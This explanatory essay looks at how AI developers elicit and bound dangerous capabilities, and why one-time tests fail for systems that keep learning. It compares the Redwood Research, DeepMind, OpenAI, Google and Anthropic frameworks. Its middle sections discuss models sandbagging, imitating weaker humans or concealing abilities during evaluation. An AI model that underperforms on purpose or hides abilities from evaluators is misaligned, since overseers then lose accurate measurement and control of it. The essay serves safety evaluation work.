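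Elicitation has no clear limit for evaluators to find. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that "there will always be some way of improving the model's capability at the task". They aim instead for the score that a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. This defines latent ability as what the system can reach with an attacker's resources. Evaluators could be cautious and put in more effort than any attacker would, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative. They leave open how much effort is right.

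Past searches for latent abilities have stopped much too early. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes Project Naptime, which gave a model a new harness for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. With the harness, the same model could exploit 71% of a set of vulnerabilities at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. According to Shah and colleagues, scores on one security benchmark rose by a factor of up to 20. The 2024 paper concludes that failing to elicit an ability is not, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks it, because no principled method shows when elicitation is complete.

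Redwood Research is more hopeful, but only under certain conditions. To establish an upper bound on what human attackers could do, a red team must be at least as capable as they are. A hundred full-time contractors, for instance, are probably more numerous and more capable than the likely lone-wolf terrorists. The model might also hold back during the test, and Redwood Research describes two ways to rule that out.

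With prompting, the developer tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing. The developer must then list the ways the model might underperform, such as sandbagging or imitating a less capable human, and argue that the helpful-only training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely.

With fine-tuning, the developer needs a different chain of claims. A model that would underperform on the test must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must remove the behaviour. Any of these claims can be false. For example, if human graders can't tell a superb answer from a good one, training won't penalise a model for giving the good one.

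### What fails when the system keeps learning

Redwood Research limits this argument to stationary deployments, in which the models and their environment stay fixed. A system that keeps what it learns violates that condition, even if nobody updates the model or the harness.

Redwood Research proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of short stationary ones and repeating the evaluation for each. This works if abilities grow slowly compared with the interval between tests, but they may grow faster. GPT-4o's jump on the Game of 24, for example, came from a single saved program. If a dangerous ability appeared as suddenly the day after a monthly test, the system would have it for most of a month before anyone measured it.

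The comparison between red team and attacker also becomes less reliable. A hundred contractors working with fresh copies may be far more skilled than an attacker, but the attacker's agent may have spent six months collecting relevant notes. The attacker could also start from a notes file or an adapter that someone else built. The red team would then have to match the attacker's accumulated experience as well as his skill.

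Even if all the conditions for fine-tuning hold on the day of the test, they are little guide to what the system will be able to do a month later, because they concern abilities that the model is hiding. If the system has not yet acquired an ability, there is no underperformance to penalise, and the model can pass the test without hiding anything.

A model's ability to learn may be hard to bring out. Redwood Research considers a model that learns by updating an internal state as it reads, much like the fast-weight systems described earlier. If it practised learning over days, it might also become able to learn over a month. But the usual algorithms for training such models work badly on very long sequences, so a developer might be unable to train the model to show month-long learning in a test. The model could then easily conceal this ability. Experiments that deliberately hide an ability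 and then try to recover it wouldn't settle the matter, because researchers can only check that they have recovered an ability if they have seen it at full strength.

If the system stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still watch what it learns and reset it, which suggests a way to recover much of the bound on its latent ability. Suppose a company wipes every agent's memory and adapters after a week. Its evaluators could give test copies two weeks of the most relevant practice they can devise, then try to elicit the dangerous ability. If the copies still fail, a deployed agent with one week of ordinary work will probably fail too. This assumes that the practice is more useful than anything the agent would meet in deployment, which is hard to guarantee. The argument doesn't work for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can make everyone who downloads it reset their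 copies.

### What developers retest, and when

Large developers' safety documents already treat test results as provisional. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests with the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but it describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model. OpenAI monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

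OpenAI's experience with Astra fits this view. OpenAI first judged that the model might reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI attributed the change to more evidence and further evaluations, so the first tests had not established an upper limit on the model's ability.

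The documents differ in what prompts a new round of tests:

| Document | What prompts new testing or analysis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, a significant change such as allowing fine-tuning, or an update with unexpectedly large gains |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* | The first external release, then later versions whose new capabilities could undermine the original case for safety |
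| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | A report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to testing for reach. Its evaluators try to add the harnesses and computation that people will probably use with the model later. They also set alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that a model triggers a warning before it could cross that level between assessments. Google checks for material changes in capability when a post-training run ends. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a regular schedule, and each report covers every publicly deployed model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists full elicitation and a timetable for evaluations among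 the usual parts of such policies. The timetable can include tests after deployment.

These rules are still changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

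Nearly all of these triggers depend on something the company does, such as finishing a training run or launching a feature. An agent that spends a month filling a notes file might not set off any of them. OpenAI's framework would probably cover the launch of a memory feature, but less clearly what one customer's agent stored in its memory over the following months. Anthropic would eventually publish another of its regular reports, but an evaluator who tested a fresh copy of the agent for that report would miss whatever older copies had learned.

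Monitoring after release could fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows risk assessment to continue after deployment and draw on such monitoring, which Google also uses. But monitoring detects what a system does, so it could miss an ability that an agent has acquired but not yet used. A company could look for such abilities by taking snapshots of its longest-running agents, with customers' permission, and giving them the same tests as a new model.
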